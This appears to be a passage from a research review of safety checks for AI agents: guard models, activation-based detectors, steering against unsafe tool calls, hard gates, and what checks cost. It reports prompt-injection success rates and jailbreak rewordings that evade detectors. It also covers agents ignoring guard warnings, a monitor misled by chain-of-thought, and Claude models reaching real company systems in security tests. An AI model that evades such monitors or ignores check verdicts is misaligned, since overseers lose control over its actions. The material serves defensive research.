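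In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a separate guard model for the same job. They used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model (7 billion parameters) to answer three questions about each proposed tool call: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call stems from an attack hidden in the material the agent has read, and whether the call is safe. Each wrong answer lowers the reward by a third of the maximum. The guard also writes a short analysis.

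They compared two ways of using the guard on AgentDojo, which tests whether planted text can divert an agent from its user's task. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

| | Planted tasks carried out | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56% | 27% |
| Guard stops the agent | 1% | 21% |
| Guard sends feedback to the agent | 1% | 43% |

Stopping the agent blocks the attack but also ends the user's task, whereas feedback lets the agent drop the planted instruction and continue the task. With an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B, feedback also prevented nearly all the attacks, and users' tasks succeeded about as often as they did without a guard.

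The content of the feedback also matters. On another set of planted attacks, the Qwen agent carried out 87% without a guard, 26% when it received only the safety rating, and 7% when it received the full analysis. This fits the earlier finding that models respond to a written verdict even when they make little use of the internal judgment behind it. Still, Mou and colleagues warn that agents sometimes do not take the feedback into account.

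The guard might approve the customer-records email, because the employee isn't malicious and nobody has planted an instruction. The company could add its rule to the description of the email tool, which the guard also reads. It is doubtful that the guard would apply the rule, because Sadhu and colleagues found a guard model that rarely changed its verdict when they reversed the governing clause.

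### Reading the harm signal directly

A detector can flag harmful requests from the model's internal activity, without the model having to state a judgment in its output. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, from the harm signal in chat models. It flags a request whose vector is closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. Latent Guard relies on the signal staying accurate when the model fails to refuse. The signal does stay accurate for jailbreaks that give the model a persona, but Chua and colleagues found that rewordings that succeed in avoiding refusal also lower the signal, so those would probably get past the detector.

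Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, combined information from every layer in a detector called SIREN. They average a text's activity over all its tokens, train a probe on each layer, and keep only the entries that matter most to that probe. They then weight each layer by how well its probe did:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

Here $f_l$ is the score of layer $l$'s probe, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. If the scores range from 0.65 to 0.85, a layer that scores 0.80 gets a weight of 0.75. A small classifier takes the weighted entries from all the layers as input and classifies the text as harmful or not. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the researchers had to train only 14 million.

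SIREN averaged an F1 score of 86 to 87 out of 100 across seven test sets, while guard models built from the same four base models averaged 71 to 83. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. The comparison favors SIREN because it was trained on examples from the same seven sets. In a fairer test, on reasoning traces from a set it hadn't seen, SIREN still beat the larger guard models by an average of 11 points. SIREN can also score a text while a model is writing it.

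SIREN can succeed even if the model hasn't assessed anything, because an average over all the tokens also carries the text's topic and vocabulary. This is a minor problem for catching harmful content but a serious one for protecting the customer records, because an ordinary email with a spreadsheet contains nothing harmful, and neither SIREN nor Latent Guard takes a rule as input. The company could train a detector on its own rule, but Sadhu and colleagues' probe stayed unreliable even after that kind of training.

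### Steering away from unsafe calls

Steering can make an unsafe call less likely without producing a verdict. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a direction for unsafe tool calls and tested whether it still worked in other languages and in larger models. They gave small models 35 harmful requests in five languages, sampled four responses to each, and recorded the share of responses that proposed an unsafe call. The direction, before they scale it to length one, is

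$$\tilde d = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{i} \left(z_{i,l} - \bar z_l\right) A_{i,l},$$

where $A_{i,l}$ is the activity at the last prompt token for request $i$ in language $l$, $z_{i,l}$ is the share of unsafe responses, $\bar z_l$ is that language's average share, and $N_l$ is its number of requests. If the average is 0.25, a request with two unsafe responses out of four gets a weight of +0.25, and one with none gets −0.25. Subtracting the direction while the model reads and writes should then make unsafe calls rarer. The researchers limited the strength so that accuracy on legitimate tool tasks fell by no more than 5 percentage points in development tests.

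A well-behaved model provides few unsafe responses to learn from, so Bonás and colleagues also took the shares from a compressed copy of each model, with its weights stored less precisely. For two of the three small models, the copy made more unsafe calls than the original. Directions based on the copies' behavior worked about as well as those based on the originals' behavior.

To move a direction into a larger model of the same family, they ran harmless prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's. The table shows how much steering reduced unsafe calls, in percentage points.

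| Where they applied the direction | Llama 3.1 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, same language | 44 | About 5 |
| Small model, other languages | 20 | About 5 |
| Larger model, through the map | 35 | 8 |

Transfer between languages was uneven. In the small Llama model, a Spanish direction cut unsafe calls in Portuguese by 48 points. In Hindi, directions from other languages cut them by only 5 points, compared with 40 for Hindi's own direction. A direction built from all five languages cut unsafe calls in Arabic, a held-out language, by 22 points. The researchers couldn't test suppression in Qwen because it made no suitable calls in the runs they used to set the strength.

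The size of these effects is uncertain. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the reduction in unsafe calls ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the calls, and no person checked the labels. When the researchers steered the same model to make more unsafe calls, a direction built from shuffled labels raised them by 47 points, compared with 28 for the transferred direction. A direction can therefore change how often the model makes unsafe calls without capturing what makes a call unsafe.

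In simulated environments where the calls ran, steering lowered the share of unsafe runs in the small Llama model from 60% to 42%. This is useful, but a company couldn't rely on it to keep its records from leaking. Steering also doesn't depend on the rule, so it would discourage the email just as strongly if the company had approved the supplier. And anyone who can edit the model's internal activity can reverse the effect. Ministral 14B refused to screen out job candidates from public schools and poor neighborhoods, but when the researchers added the direction instead of subtracting it, the model proposed the call that would do so.

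### Connecting the verdict to the action

A check prevents violations only if its verdict changes what happens next. Let $r$ be the share of violations that a check catches, and $k$ the share of those that the agent commits anyway. The share that still happens is

$$u = (1 - r) + rk.$$

If a check catches 95% of violations but only issues warnings, and the agent ignores half the warnings, 52.5% of violations still occur. A check that catches 80% and blocks every one it catches leaves 20%. Self-assessment after the reply is too late to prevent a violation in that reply, however accurate it is, and can only help prevent later ones.

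A hard gate outside the model makes $k$ zero. Claude Fable 5 has such a gate for certain topics, and it doesn't depend on Fable's own judgment. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of separate classifiers that flag requests as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and send them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of letting Fable respond.

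For the customer records, the email software could hold every message that carries an attachment to an outside address until a verifier approves it, and the assistant could not override a rejection. Tang and colleagues' loop would need a similar rule for when the last allowed proposal is still unsafe. The company could also block all files from its customer database without using a language model, but that would miss customer names that the assistant had pasted into the message itself. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, expects companies to combine the two approaches, using a model's self-checks for subtle cases and fixed controls that the model's arguments can't change.

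A gate works only while it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal-use setting that disabled both blocking and logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but nobody could have known that before the review. With separate switches, logging could have stayed on while blocking was off, leaving a record of flagged conversations.

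The alternative is to train the connection into the model. Deliberative alignment does this for written policy reasoning, and counterfactual reflection training does it for unspoken concerns. Training can cover actions that developers didn't anticipate when they designed a gate, but they then have to measure $k$, for instance by switching the written verdict between "forbidden" and "allowed" and counting how often the action changes to match.

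### What the checks cost

False alarms are the most visible drawback, and they add up over a long task. In the AgentDojo records that Mou and colleagues used to test guards, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe steps but also flagged about 62% of the 868 safe ones (calculated from the published scores). A planted instruction somewhere in the history was often enough to trigger a false alarm. The trained guard missed about a tenth of the unsafe steps and flagged about 7% of the safe ones. At that 7% rate, a task with four safe steps has roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If the guard responds by stopping the agent, the whole task fails, whereas sending feedback may only delay it briefly.

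Fable's classifiers show how strict a gate can become. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut such switches on biology questions by about 85%.

How much a check delays the assistant depends on where it runs. Self-assessment doesn't delay the reply, and a detector on internal activity can reuse vectors that the network has already computed. A verifier, however, has to finish before each action. Mou and colleagues' guard took 1.36 seconds per check, compared with 8.75 seconds for a more elaborate checklist-based system. The guard's feedback also lengthened the text that the agents had to process, by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen. But GPT-4o needed 3.8 steps per task instead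 of 6.4, probably because it stopped following the planted instructions.

A model that judges itself may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. As O'Shei points out, a separate moderation model may understand less, but it is isolated from the prompt that led the assistant to cooperate. Self-assessment is also limited by gaps in its teacher's knowledge, and a model that deceived the user could deceive the reviewer too. Tang and colleagues' results show that self-checking can work well when the agent knows about a risk but fails to act on it. Self-checking can't help when the model doesn't recognize the risk either when acting or when reviewing.

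Even a separate monitor can repeat the agent's mistake if it reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning seems to have misled the monitor as well as the agent. In the customer records example, the assistant's argument that the request is urgent can't influence a verifier that sees only the rule, the file and the address.

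Retraining can also make detectors on internal activity less reliable, because it can change the internal layout they depend on. The evidence for this is indirect. Assistant training rotated the directions for moral content in Olmo 3 by about 40 degrees. A detector that still read along an old direction would pick up only about 77% of a signal of the same strength, since the cosine of 40 degrees is 0.77. Its cutoff could also be wrong, as happened when Chen and colleagues moved a probe from judgment prompts to action prompts. Some signals are more stable, such as the one Latent Guard reads, which changed little when researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

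A developer would therefore have to retest a detector after every update and possibly refit it. The linear map in *PRISM* might make this easier, because it needs only harmless prompts that both versions of the model have processed. However, Bonás and colleagues used the map to move steering directions between models of different sizes. Whether it would also keep a detector accurate across versions of the same model is untested.
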